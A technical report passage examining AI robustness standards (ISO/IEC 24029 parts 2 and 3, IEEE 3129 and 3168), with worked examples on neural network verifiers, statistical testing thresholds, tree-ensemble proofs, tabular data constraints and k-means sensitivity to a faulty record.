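Another set shows how verifiers can handle more realistic changes. It places a generative model in front of a classifier of handwritten digits, so that a few numbers control how much the digit slants. The winner solved all 72 problems, but the proofs cover only slants that the generative model can produce.

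Solve rates also depend on how the designers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple method could already verify, so the rates understate how many ordinary images a tool could handle. Another set's designer first tested classifiers on 10,000 images each, without such a filter. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, α,β-CROWN proved that the best classifier would label 66% of the images correctly despite any such change. At 8/255, the best result was 35%. That classifier's ordinary accuracy was 57%, compared with 84% for the one at 2/255. The designer had trained all these networks specifically to make proofs easier.

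### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Some of these were faulty counterexamples, which are easy to detect by running the network on them. A false proof is harder to catch, because someone has to find the counterexample that the tool missed.

On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may be better at this task, but a program that always answered "proved" could also have scored 100%. The set's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on two other sets.

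Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the running network can behave slightly differently from the function in the proof. Ladner and colleagues note that this can change the verdict for inputs very close to the boundary between two labels. A provider that relies on a proof should therefore record the tool, its version and the numerical precision, and ideally check the result with a second tool.

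### Transformers and language models

The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component to make verification easier. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Transformers are hard to verify because self-attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose each number in a pair can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When both are 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the linear bounds in the method Liu and colleagues set out to improve allow anything from 0 to 0.5. A self-attention layer adds up many such products, and the errors grow from layer to layer.

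Liu and colleagues tightened these bounds and tested their method on 1,400 tasks, using ten models that classify text as positive or negative. On most tasks, it proved stability more precisely than the earlier method. However, they describe transformer verification as being "at a very early stage", and they tested only classifiers, not text generators.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token (a word or part of a word) after very small changes to the embeddings. With a radius of 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, which the researchers had to raise from 1.5 to 2 to eliminate false certificates. This lowered the rate to 40%. Because they chose the factor by experiment, the certificates are strong evidence but not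 proofs in the standard's sense.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied GPT-2 and four newer models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They wanted to prove that the simpler networks researchers use to interpret a language model behave like the parts they stand in for. They checked each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. Even a perfect verifier could not prove GPT-2 robust to the synonym in those cases, because the next token does change.

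Memory is a practical obstacle. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard tools need to hold all of a network's weights and the extra matrices for the bounds on one graphics processor. They have adapted α,β-CROWN's software to spread the work over several processors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) is fairly optimistic that verifiers will eventually prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters, but more memory would not tighten the bounds.

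### In scope but not in practice

ISO/IEC's claim about "all types of neural networks" is true only in the weak sense that a tester can try to calculate bounds for any trained network, since it is a mathematical function, and the standard accepts "no answer" as a result. But "no answer" doesn't give a provider the proof it needs to show robustness.

In practice, the standard works for small networks that control machines or classify a few meaningful inputs, and for some image classifiers under tiny perturbations. Binarized networks and small transformers are borderline. No tool in the competition produced a proof for the binarized traffic-sign classifiers. The standard also covers full-size language models and other large transformers, whether they classify, generate content or serve as general-purpose models, but these can't be verified in practice. Outsiders often can't use the tools on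 commercial models of any kind, because the tools need the network's weights, which many developers keep secret.

Faster verifiers would close only part of this method gap. To verify the language model that writes X-ray reports, the tester would still need a mathematical definition of "the same findings", and none of the four properties provides one.

A provider can still use the standard for part of a system. One suggestion from the work on the sentence-classifier problems is to use a small verified network to filter inputs before they reach a larger model. A hospital could then have a proof for the filter, but not for the model that writes the reports.

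## Measuring robustness by testing: the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

When no tool can prove that a network is robust, a provider has to test it on a sample of inputs and estimate how it would handle the rest. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series describes statistical methods for doing this. The latest text is the December 2025 draft, which BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment in February 2026 as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026). ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026, and its project page still lists it as under development.

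### Duties from planning to retirement

The draft sets out duties for a network's whole life. The table marks those that it only recommends.

| Stage | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Inception | Specify robustness goals and metrics, and set thresholds |
| Design and development | Describe the data, and set thresholds for newly discovered risks |
| Verification and validation | Test each part of the domain against its threshold |
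| Deployment | Check whether new hardware or less precise arithmetic breaks a threshold (recommended) |
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect representative data and repeat the tests with the same thresholds |
| Continuous validation | Test a model that keeps learning on both new and old data |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the earlier tests and document how the network and its domain have changed |
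| Retirement | Carry out a final assessment (recommended) |

A tester can find the relevant perturbations by breaking the domain into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for a self-driving car. The tester can also start from failures in real use and look for causes that nobody had listed.

Before launch, the tester has to consider each perturbation separately where possible, and also test "meaningful combinations". An X-ray classifier might work on a rotated image and on a blurred one, but fail on an image that is both. Ten perturbations form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so how thorough the test is depends heavily on which ones the tester considers meaningful.

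The draft sets weaker rules for models that keep learning than for other models. Other models must meet the same thresholds as before launch, but for models that keep learning, the provider only has to assess the model and record the results. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and its X-ray classifier learns to read the new images but gets worse at those from the old scanner. Testing on both kinds of image would reveal this, but the draft doesn't specify how much worse the classifier may get.

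The draft lets the provider decide how often to repeat the tests, based on a risk assessment. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) is stricter, saying that a system that keeps learning must be reassessed each time it changes unless the learning process comes with guarantees. The draft also has no test for feedback loops, which Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers.

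### Inside and outside the domain

In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the system's intended domain. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, ISO/IEC give as examples background voices, a poor microphone and rare words borrowed from English. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns conditions outside the domain, such as speakers of Austrian German. Testing the system on these speakers shows users how it would perform in Austria, but doesn't mean that it is suitable for use there.

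A change in proportions can also count as OOD. In another of the draft's examples, a system is intended for equal numbers of men and women, but in practice 80% of its speakers are men. If it gets 92% of women's words right and 86% of men's, its overall accuracy falls from 89% to 87.2%, although there is no new kind of speaker.

The draft is inconsistent about which data counts as in-domain. Its definition places differently distributed data outside the domain, but its clause on in-domain robustness also includes distribution shift. X-rays from another hospital could therefore be classified either way. Testers have to document which kind of robustness they are testing, but two testers could label the same test differently.

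A system can also be robust because it detects unfamiliar inputs and hands them to a person. If someone gives a chest X-ray classifier an image of a knee, the classifier should give a warning. The tester measures how reliably the system flags such inputs.

### Five measurements and three kinds of dataset

| Measurement | Result | Use in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Fall in a metric, such as accuracy, between normal and changed conditions | Pass or fail |
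| Response to a set perturbation | Share of test cases that pass or fail | Pass or fail |
| Failure probability | Estimated chance that the network violates a robustness property | Pass or fail |
| Separability | Estimated size of the smallest change that alters a decision | Comparing models |
| Curvature | How strongly the network's outputs curve as the inputs vary | Comparing models |

For metrics to measure the performance drop, the draft refers to ISO/IEC TS 4213 for tasks such as classification and clustering, and to a document still in preparation for language tasks. Measuring the drop requires correct answers, which can slow down monitoring. For example, a hospital may have to wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis.

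The draft's examples of testing the response to a set perturbation come from CheckList, a method for testing language systems. A tester can swap neighbouring letters or add a random web address to a social media post, then check that the output stays the same. For sentiment analysis, the tester can add a positive phrase and check that the system's confidence in the label "positive" doesn't fall by more than a chosen amount.

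The draft distinguishes three kinds of dataset. A *common dataset* is a single collection of ordinary inputs, which the tester can alter automatically, for example by rotating X-rays. *Instance-level contrastive data* consists of pairs that differ only in the condition under test, such as the same sentence recorded in a quiet room and beside a road. *Set-level contrastive data* consists of two separate collections, such as X-rays from two hospitals. Pairs give the cleanest comparison, but they can be impossible to collect, for example when patients would have to travel abroad for a second X-ray.

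The draft also describes cross-validation and bootstrap resampling, in which the tester retrains the network several times on different selections of the data and compares the results. These methods assess the training procedure more than the particular network the provider sells. Retraining a large model many times would also be very expensive.

### A 5-point drop in accuracy

Suppose the X-ray classifier labels 94% of 1,000 images from its original hospital correctly, and 89% of 1,000 images from another hospital. The measured drop is 5 percentage points, but another sample of patients would give a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this chance variation, is

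√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0124,

or 1.24 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 2.6 to 7.4 points.

The classifier fails with a threshold of 4 points and passes with a threshold of 6. Both thresholds lie inside the interval, so the data are not enough to establish either result. The draft still treats a system as robust whenever the measured drop is below the threshold, and it does not require a confidence interval or a minimum number of test cases.

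A stricter standard could require the whole interval to lie below the threshold. The classifier would then fail the 6-point test too. If the measured drop stayed at 5 points, the provider would need about 6,000 images in each set to pass.

Pairing the images, so that the same patients appear in both sets, reduces the uncertainty. Suppose the tester instead blurs the original 1,000 images, which turns 55 correct labels into wrong ones and 5 wrong labels into correct ones. The drop is again 5 points, but the interval now runs only from 3.5 to 6.5. That is still too wide to decide whether the system passes if the threshold is 4 or 6 points.

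Failure rates under a fixed perturbation have the same problem. If 14 of 1,000 labels change after rotation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 2.3%, so a pass at a 2% threshold could be due to chance.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) suggests that standards could require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics. It also suggests that laboratories report how much results vary across runs and hardware configurations, which matters most for models with random outputs. Both requirements would fit into the draft without changing its methods.

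### No failures in 300 trials

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a fairly high failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent random trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.01% requires about 30,000 trials without a failure.

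Some industries need much lower failure rates. Corso and colleagues mention aviation requirements as strict as one failure per billion hours. By the same arithmetic, showing this through random testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

The draft therefore includes methods from reliability engineering, such as multi-level splitting, that look for rare failures more efficiently. Suppose noise changes an image's label in 1 of 10,000 cases. The tester generates 1,000 noisy versions, keeps the tenth that come closest to changing the label, generates more versions like these, and again keeps the closest tenth. If the closest tenth in the fourth round do change the label, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. This takes about 4,000 samples, and ordinary random testing with that many would probably find no failures. The estimate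 can still miss a kind of failure that none of the early samples came close to.

None of these figures bounds the worst case. If one noise pattern in a billion changes the label, 30,000 random trials have only a 0.003% chance of finding it. An attacker who knows the network's weights doesn't have to search at random and may find it quickly. ISO/IEC acknowledge that statistical methods, unlike sound formal ones, give no guarantees.

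Two of the draft's other examples under this heading measure uncertainty, which is a poor substitute for failure probability. Shannon entropy is low when a model assigns nearly all the probability to one label. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions vary across repeated runs. The draft treats low values of both as signs of robustness. But Corso and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a two-label classifier is always 100% confident and right only half the time. Its entropy is zero, which is the best possible value by the draft's measure.

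### Why two measurements only compare models

Separability metrics estimate how far an input can move before the network's decision changes. For example, the small network from the section on formal proofs gives the input (0.6, 0.2) a score of 0.7, and that score can change by at most 2 for each unit that the inputs move. The score therefore can't reach zero within a distance of 0.7 / 2 = 0.35, which is the exact limit for that input.

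Nobody knows the steepest possible slope in a large network, so the tester estimates it by measuring slopes at many sampled points and applying extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about maxima and minima. If the estimate for the small network were 1.75 instead of 2, the calculated limit would be 0.4, although failures start at 0.35.

The draft recommends using this method only to compare models. It doesn't explain why, but an estimated limit can be too high without any visible sign. A comparison between two models can still be right if their estimates are off by similar amounts.

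Curvature analysis assumes that real data occupy only a small, smooth part of all possible inputs. For example, very few random arrangements of pixels look like chest X-rays. The network maps this smooth surface of inputs to a surface of outputs, and the tester measures how much the output surface curves. A flatter surface suggests that small input changes have less effect.

A curvature value doesn't translate into a number of wrong diagnoses, so it's not obvious where to set a threshold. A classifier that labels every patient healthy would have a perfectly flat output. The draft again recommends using the measure only to compare models, but a provider with one model has nothing to compare it with, and the better of two models may still be too fragile to use.

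### Setting a threshold

The three pass-or-fail measurements all need a justified threshold, but the draft gives neither a value nor a procedure for choosing one. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that Part 3 alone could be specific enough for different contexts, and they were right about thresholds.

There are good reasons not to set universal thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the tests and sector standards to add the thresholds. Until those sector standards exist, each provider has to choose its own thresholds.

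The draft also lets providers who set no threshold at inception set one during development, after "a baseline performance evaluation". By then, a provider may already know roughly how the model responds to perturbations, so the threshold is no longer truly set in advance. The draft doesn't require anyone independent to approve the threshold.

One way to justify a threshold is to work backwards from harm. Suppose a hospital screens 20,000 people a year, of whom 200 have tuberculosis, and the classifier finds 90% of them and misses 20. If the hospital accepts at most six more missed cases a year from a new scanner, the share of ill patients found can drop by up to 3 percentage points. An inspector can then question the hospital's choice of six.

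The threshold also determines how much data the test needs. With X-rays from 200 ill patients in each set, the margin of error on the drop is about 6 points, twice the threshold. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 6,900 ill patients in each set, more than this hospital sees in 30 years. The provider would have to pool data from many hospitals, use pairs or accept a less certain conclusion.

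### Two sentences on measuring attacks

The draft's clause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. The first suggests measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. The second names methods for creating the perturbations, including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The fast gradient sign method changes every input value by one small step in the direction that most increases the error, and projected gradient descent repeats such steps. The clause uses "can", which in standards expresses a possibility, not a requirement.

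Corso and colleagues describe the same measurement in nearly the same words, but also specify how they ran it. They combined four attacks, allowed each input value to change by at most 3/255 of its range, and divided the accuracy under attack by the ordinary accuracy. The draft lets the tester choose the attack and its strength. A weak attack finds fewer failures, so a provider could make a fragile network look robust by choosing one.

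Misclassification also requires a model to assign inputs to classes. If an attacker gets a language model to write a false X-ray report, there may be no wrong label to count.

### Does improving one metric improve the others?

Corso and colleagues, at Stanford University, tested more than 500 models to see whether a network that passes one robustness test also does well on others. The models identified animal species in photos, land use in satellite images and breast cancer in tissue samples. The researchers measured each model's ordinary accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to attacks, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right) and detection of OOD inputs.

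The five metrics were largely independent. Almost all changes to training improved only one metric, according to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which funded the research. For example, adding edited copies of images to the training data affected robustness to moderate distribution shifts but did not clearly improve calibration or OOD detection.

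Pre-training was the main exception. Models first trained on a large, general dataset scored over 10% better on an average of the five metrics than models trained from scratch, mostly because they were more robust, though they lost a little ordinary accuracy. Combining several models also improved the average.

The researchers' definition of robustness probably explains part of the independence. They divided accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, which removes much of the connection between the two. On the animal and satellite tasks, models with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to be more accurate after a distribution shift. All the models were image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to text or to today's much larger models.

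Robustness to artificial image corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to real changes, such as tissue samples from another hospital. A provider therefore can't replace a test on another hospital's samples with a cheaper test on blurred images. CSET concludes that a single testing procedure for reliability would be a mistake, and that regulators should decide which aspects of reliability matter for each use. The draft requires providers to identify the risks to robustness, but it has no minimum list of perturbations, so a provider that overlooks a risk can still pass every test it sets itself.

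### IEEE standards for images and language

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has published two robustness standards for particular tasks. One of them, IEEE 3129 (IEEE, 2023), covers image recognition services. It contains test specifications and indicators for both attacks and common corruptions, which are usually changes such as noise, blur or fog. Its scope statement, also in OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, includes robustness requirements and a framework for assessing services under various settings. Independent laboratories can use the standard to score individual products.

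IEEE 3168 (IEEE, 2024) covers language services that use machine learning. It sorts perturbations into categories, provides test cases for each, and defines metrics and how to calculate them. The perturbations can be accidental, such as characters or words deleted, added or repeated at random, or deliberate, such as characters, words or sentences that an attacker has chosen to cause incorrect results. The standard also describes typical uses of language services and the tests that apply to each. Tamponi and colleagues found this kind of guidance missing from robustness standards, but they do not discuss either IEEE document.

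Both standards cover a narrower range of tasks than the ISO/IEC series but a broader range of technology. Their scope statements don't limit them to neural networks, so a text classifier based on a support vector machine would fall under IEEE 3168, but a decision tree that predicts tuberculosis from blood values would fall under neither standard. Customers usually access language services over the internet, and IEEE intends the tests for users as well as developers. Neither standard is harmonised, so following them gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

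The scope of IEEE 3168 describes the range of possible outputs as "almost infinite in some tasks". Counting changed outputs fails for such tasks, including summarising hospital letters, for the same reason it fails for generated X-ray reports.

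## Supervised models that are not neural networks

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers only neural networks, so it leaves out models such as a decision tree that approves or rejects loan applications. The gap is mainly one of scope, because most of the methods would work on the tree. It has only two possible outputs, so a tester can easily count how many decisions change when the inputs are perturbed. However, the tester has to define perturbations differently than for images.

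### Trees, linear models and nearest neighbours

These models usually work on tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a loan application, and each column is a feature, such as income.

A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is at least 30,000. Each path ends in a leaf, which contains the prediction. Developers often combine many trees into an ensemble. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes the two most common kinds. In a random forest, each tree trains independently on a random selection of the features. In a gradient boosted ensemble, each new tree trains on the cases earlier trees got wrong, and the model adds up all the trees' scores.

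A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. A *nearest-neighbour* model stores its training examples and gives a new case the most common label among the examples most similar to it.

Boosted trees are "among the most popular machine learning techniques in practice", according to *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019). Tamponi and colleagues note that decision trees and support vector machines often work well with little data, while neural networks need more. Lenders have long used linear models to score credit applications, and credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act whatever type of model is used. It is less clear how common these models are in hiring software, but a tool that ranks candidates by qualifications, test scores and years of experience also uses tabular data.

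### The proposed Part 5

SC 42 has considered extending the 24029 series to such models. At a meeting in Seoul in April 2024, it registered a preliminary work item for a fifth part, "Applicability of the methodology to other artificial intelligence algorithms" (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). A preliminary work item lets experts develop an idea before national standards bodies vote on whether to start a project. The editor of the proposed part was Arnault Ioualalen, who also edited the first three parts. The proposed part is unrelated to Part 5 of the European draft prEN 18229.

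The proposal had made little progress by October 2024. David Filip, who heads the SC 42 working group on trustworthiness, first listed a ballot on Part 5 among the group's planned recommendations in his slides for that month's meeting in Versailles (Filip, 2024, *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*). The final version adds "needs more work". The group had held 41 online meetings since Seoul, and the breakdown by project shows none for Part 5. Part 3 was also short of experts, and the group cancelled two of its meetings for lack of contributions.

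ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) accordingly launched no ballot on Part 5. They did launch one on a technical specification for assessing the reliability of AI systems, which ISO/IEC (2024) list as TS 25570. It may overlap with Part 5, because its scope is not limited to neural networks and SC 42's quality model places robustness under reliability. But it grew out of a separate preliminary item with a different editor, so it is not a renamed Part 5.

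There appears to be no later public record of a ballot, new title or cancellation for Part 5, so the proposal has most likely stalled. But SC 42's experts knew about the gap. Filip listed "Robustness of AI (as opposed to NN only)" among the outstanding topics a year before Tamponi and colleagues published their criticism.

### Which tests carry over

A tester can change inputs and count how many decisions change without knowing what kind of model made the decisions. The three pass-or-fail measurements in the draft of Part 3 (performance drop, response to a set perturbation and failure probability) therefore apply to trees, linear models and nearest-neighbour models. The confidence intervals apply as well, because 14 changed decisions out of 1,000 give the same margin of error whether the decisions are about loans or X-rays.

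Methods that use slopes do not work on trees. A tree's output stays constant between cut-offs and jumps at each one. If the cut-off is an income of 30,000, the output is the same at 30,049, 30,050 and 30,051, so the slope at 30,050 is zero. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent use the slope to decide which way to change the input, so they cannot find the nearby cut-off. A provider that ran only these attacks could report a perfect result for a fragile tree.

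The two measurements that the draft recommends only for comparing models, separability and curvature, have the same problem. The separability method divides a score by the steepest slope it finds. For a tree, the slope is zero at nearly every sampled point, so the estimated safe distance is infinite. The curvature is also zero. Multi-level splitting, the draft's method for finding rare failures, may not work on a single tree either, because all inputs in the same leaf have the same score and the tester cannot tell which ones are closest to a change.

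For linear models, the tester can calculate the worst case by hand, without a solver. Suppose each euro of income adds 0.001 to a loan applicant's score and each euro of debt subtracts 0.002. If income can be wrong by 500 euros and debt by 200, the score can fall by at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. An applicant whose score is 1.2 above the cut-off would therefore stay above it.

A nearest-neighbour model that uses only the closest example has a simple robustness guarantee. Suppose the closest approved case is at distance 2 from a new applicant and the closest rejected case is at distance 5. Moving the applicant by r changes each distance by at most r, so the model will still approve the applicant as long as r is less than (5 − 2) / 2 = 1.5. The guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance. If income is in euros and employment in years, a difference of 10 euros counts as much as a difference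 of 10 years.

### Exact proofs for tree ensembles

For a single decision tree, the tester can calculate the smallest change that would move the input into each leaf, then keep the smallest of those that alter the prediction. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

Ensembles are harder because the trees interact. Suppose two boosted trees score an applicant with an income of 30,500, which could be wrong by up to 1,000, and the lender approves any total above zero. Tree A gives −1 below 30,000 and +3 otherwise. Tree B gives +2 below 31,000 and −2 otherwise. Adding the lowest score from each tree gives −3, which suggests that the decision could change. But that would require an income both below 30,000 and at least 31,000. Only three combinations of leaves are possible:

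| Income | Tree A | Tree B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,500 to 29,999 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| 30,000 to 30,999 | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| 31,000 to 31,500 | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The lowest possible total is +1, so the approval is proved stable.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm does the same for many trees and features. Each leaf corresponds to a box, meaning a range of values for each feature. The algorithm builds a graph with a point for every leaf and connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, they all share at least one input. A single input can therefore reach a combination of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when the leaves form a clique, a set of points that are all connected to each other. Of these cliques, the one with the lowest total score gives the exact worst case.

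Twenty-five trees with 1,024 leaves each have about 10^75 combinations of one leaf per tree, although no input can reach most of them. The algorithm solves small groups of trees first and then merges the groups. The tester can stop at any point and still have a valid lower bound on the score. On models trained on ten datasets, Chen and colleagues found that the algorithm was hundreds of times faster than an earlier solver-based method and gave tight bounds for boosted ensembles with hundreds of deep trees.

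Other researchers translate the model and the property into a logical formula and give it to a solver. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* presents one such tool, VeriGB, which handled accurate models with hundreds of trees on three public datasets.

Verification time can still grow quickly as trees are added. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) reports results for random forests that detect vehicle collisions, with trees up to ten tests deep. Verifying 20 trees took 56 seconds, and verifying 25 took 286. If every five additional trees kept multiplying the time by five, 50 trees would take about 10 days. Boosted ensembles with the same settings took much less time.

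Verifying the robustness of a tree ensemble is NP-complete in general, so every known exact method can take exponential time on the hardest cases. One response is to train models that are easier to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) does this with a "large-spread condition". Roughly, different trees cannot split the same feature at nearly the same value, so a small change in a feature such as income can affect at most one tree.

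The results also show why ordinary accuracy is not enough. The 20-tree forest was 90.4% accurate on the test samples, but its classification was correct throughout the region around the sample for only 48.9% of them. Deeper trees were more accurate but less robust. VeriGB's developers also found that shallow trees tended to be more robust, even when accuracy was similar. In their tests, a model's confidence was a poor indicator of its robustness, which is another reason to doubt the entropy measure in the draft of Part 3.

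The series includes language models, which no tool can yet fully verify, but excludes models that formal methods can often handle well.

### Why a distance is the wrong perturbation for a table

The standard formula for local stability lets every input value rise or fall by up to ε. This makes sense for pixels, which all measure brightness on the same scale. But if a tester scaled the columns of a loan application to run from 0 to 1 and set ε to 0.1, the region around one applicant would include applicants who couldn't exist, such as people who are one-tenth self-employed, have 2.3 children, or are several years younger than their date of birth implies.

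Features can also depend on each other. *TabularBench* (2024) names such constraints as a significant difference between tables and other types of data. For example, a form might list three debts and their total. If the tester changes one debt but not the total, the application could not exist. Similarly, an applicant with debts of 12,000 and an income of 30,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40. If the true income is 29,000, the ratio must rise to 0.41, and a test that leaves it at 0.40 may miss a failure.

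The region within this distance therefore includes impossible applications, which produce false alarms, and can leave realistic mistakes far outside it. For example, a clerk who selects "self-employed" instead of "employed" moves that feature across its whole range. A blank field, another common error, has no natural distance from a completed one.

Most of these limits are easy to build into an exact test. A fixed feature gets a range of zero width, and a categorical feature gets a list of permitted values. Sums and ratios are harder, because overlapping boxes may contain no application that satisfies the equation. The clique method could then report a failure that cannot happen. A solver can avoid this if the tester adds the equation to the formula.

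### When a change of 51 is a failure

A decision tree that approves loans at an income of 30,000 or more will approve an applicant with 30,050 but reject the same applicant if the income falls by 51, to 29,999. Whether the rejection is a failure depends on why the income figure changed.

If the applicant still earns 30,050 and the difference of 51 comes from rounding or a misread payslip, the tree has rejected someone it should have approved. If the applicant's income really fell by 51, the tree has applied the lender's rule correctly. The tree receives the same input either way, so no calculation on the model alone can distinguish the two cases. If the applicant lied about the 51, the AI Act would treat it as a cybersecurity problem.

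The draft of Part 3 includes this issue as the question of whether a system should keep its output unchanged or produce a different one within a limit. For tabular data, the tester has to answer that question for each feature and each cause of change. If a value changes because of a measurement error, the output should be stable. If the change is real, the tester can instead check the direction in which the output moves, for example that a higher income never lowers the score. The two-tree ensemble above fails this check because its total drops from 5 to 1 when income reaches 31,000, even though the approval was stable.

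A decision tree with a cut-off cannot be stable for every applicant. If the cut-off is an income of 30,000 and recorded incomes can be wrong by 100, an error could change the decision for anyone between 29,900 and 30,100, unless another feature decides the outcome. The lender can reduce the harm by asking these applicants for a second document or having a person review their cases.

### Benchmarks for tabular robustness

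Researchers have built benchmarks that account for the constraints between features, but the main ones test neural networks. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) covers ten threat models (descriptions of what an attacker knows and can change). It compares three families of tabular neural network: models that first re-encode the features, transformers, and models that rely on regularization (a penalty on complexity during training). The paper describes research on attacks against tabular models as "still in its infancy".

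*TabularBench* presents itself as the first comprehensive robustness benchmark for deep learning classifiers on tabular data. It compares network architectures and defences, including data augmentation, which adds artificial examples to the training data. Attacks in the benchmark must follow the application's rules and stay within what an attacker could realistically do.

A lender with a boosted ensemble could reuse the constraints from these benchmarks, but not the scores, which apply to other models. The benchmarks also measure deliberate attacks, such as an applicant searching for the most profitable lie, while the robustness requirement in Article 15(4) concerns accidental errors, such as a clerk mistyping a number. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that a model meets that requirement.

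### A specification for tabular models

A standard for these models could keep the general method of Part 3 and add rules for describing tabular data. The draft already requires a description of the data and suggests attributes such as nominal ranges, available categories, missing values and noise, but its list does not include relations between features. The table gives a specification for a loan model, with illustrative numbers.

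| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Applications from adults with incomes from 10,000 to 200,000 |
| Allowed changes per feature | Income and debts can vary, employment type can switch to a category that clerks often confuse with it, and age stays fixed |
| Constraints between features | Total debt equals the sum of the debts, and the debt-to-income ratio matches its parts |
| Error ranges | Up to 100 for income and 50 for each debt |
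| Robustness property | The decision stays the same |
| Measurement | Exact test on 10,000 past applications |
| Threshold | An allowed error can flip at most 1% of decisions |

The error ranges should come from evidence, such as a comparison of the incomes on past applications with those on tax records. Otherwise, a provider could pass by assuming that its data contain almost no errors. Real changes need a separate test with its own property, such as the check on direction.

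The standard also has to define the flip rate, because exact and sampled tests measure different things. Suppose only income can be wrong, and 120 of the 10,000 applicants have incomes spread evenly between 29,900 and 30,100. An exact test counts all 120, since some error of up to 100 would flip each decision, giving a flip rate of 1.2%. A sampled test that draws one error per applicant uniformly between −100 and 100 would flip about 30 decisions, or 0.3%. If the standard allows a flip rate of up to 1%, the same tree fails the exact test but passes the sampled one.

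## Unsupervised models: clustering, anomaly detection and embeddings

The labels a clustering algorithm assigns have no fixed meaning, so a changed label does not always mean a changed grouping. If the algorithm sorts a shop's customers into groups 1 and 2, and a second run swaps the two numbers, every label changes although the groups are identical. By contrast, a tester can see whether a loan decision has flipped, because "approve" means the same thing before and after the perturbation.

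Two other common unsupervised tasks are anomaly detection and embedding. An anomaly detection model learns what normal data look like and flags whatever deviates, such as an unusual payment or a failing pump. An embedding model turns each text or image into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar numbers. Search engines and other models then use these numbers. Developers train many embedding models without human-written labels.

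A performance drop is often undefined for clustering, anomaly detection and embeddings. Clusters, such as groups of customers, have no correct version to compare with, and neither do embeddings. An anomaly detector can be right or wrong about whether a pump is failing, but its provider may have very few recorded failures to test it on.

Once a clustering algorithm has formed its groups, a tester can alter one customer's record and check whether that customer changes group, much as they would alter a loan applicant's record to see whether the decision changes. But a shop may recalculate the groups every month, and a faulty record in the new data can change the groups for everyone.

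### One faulty record

The k-means algorithm looks for k centres that minimise the squared error, the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose six customers buy 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 items a month. With k = 2, the best grouping puts the first three customers in one group and the last three in the other, with centres at 1 and 11 and a squared error of 4. A clerk then adds a seventh customer and types 100 instead of 10.

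| Groups | Centres | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and 10, 11, 12, 100 | 1 and 33.25 | 5,944.75 |
| 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 100 | 6 and 100 | 154 |

The best solution now puts all six original customers together. Any entry above about 25 would have the same effect. In a shop with 12,000 customers spread evenly over the same six values, a single entry above about 559 would be enough.

The adjusted Rand index measures how far two groupings of the same items agree. It looks at pairs of items, so the names of the groups don't matter:

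(pairs together in both groupings − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance).

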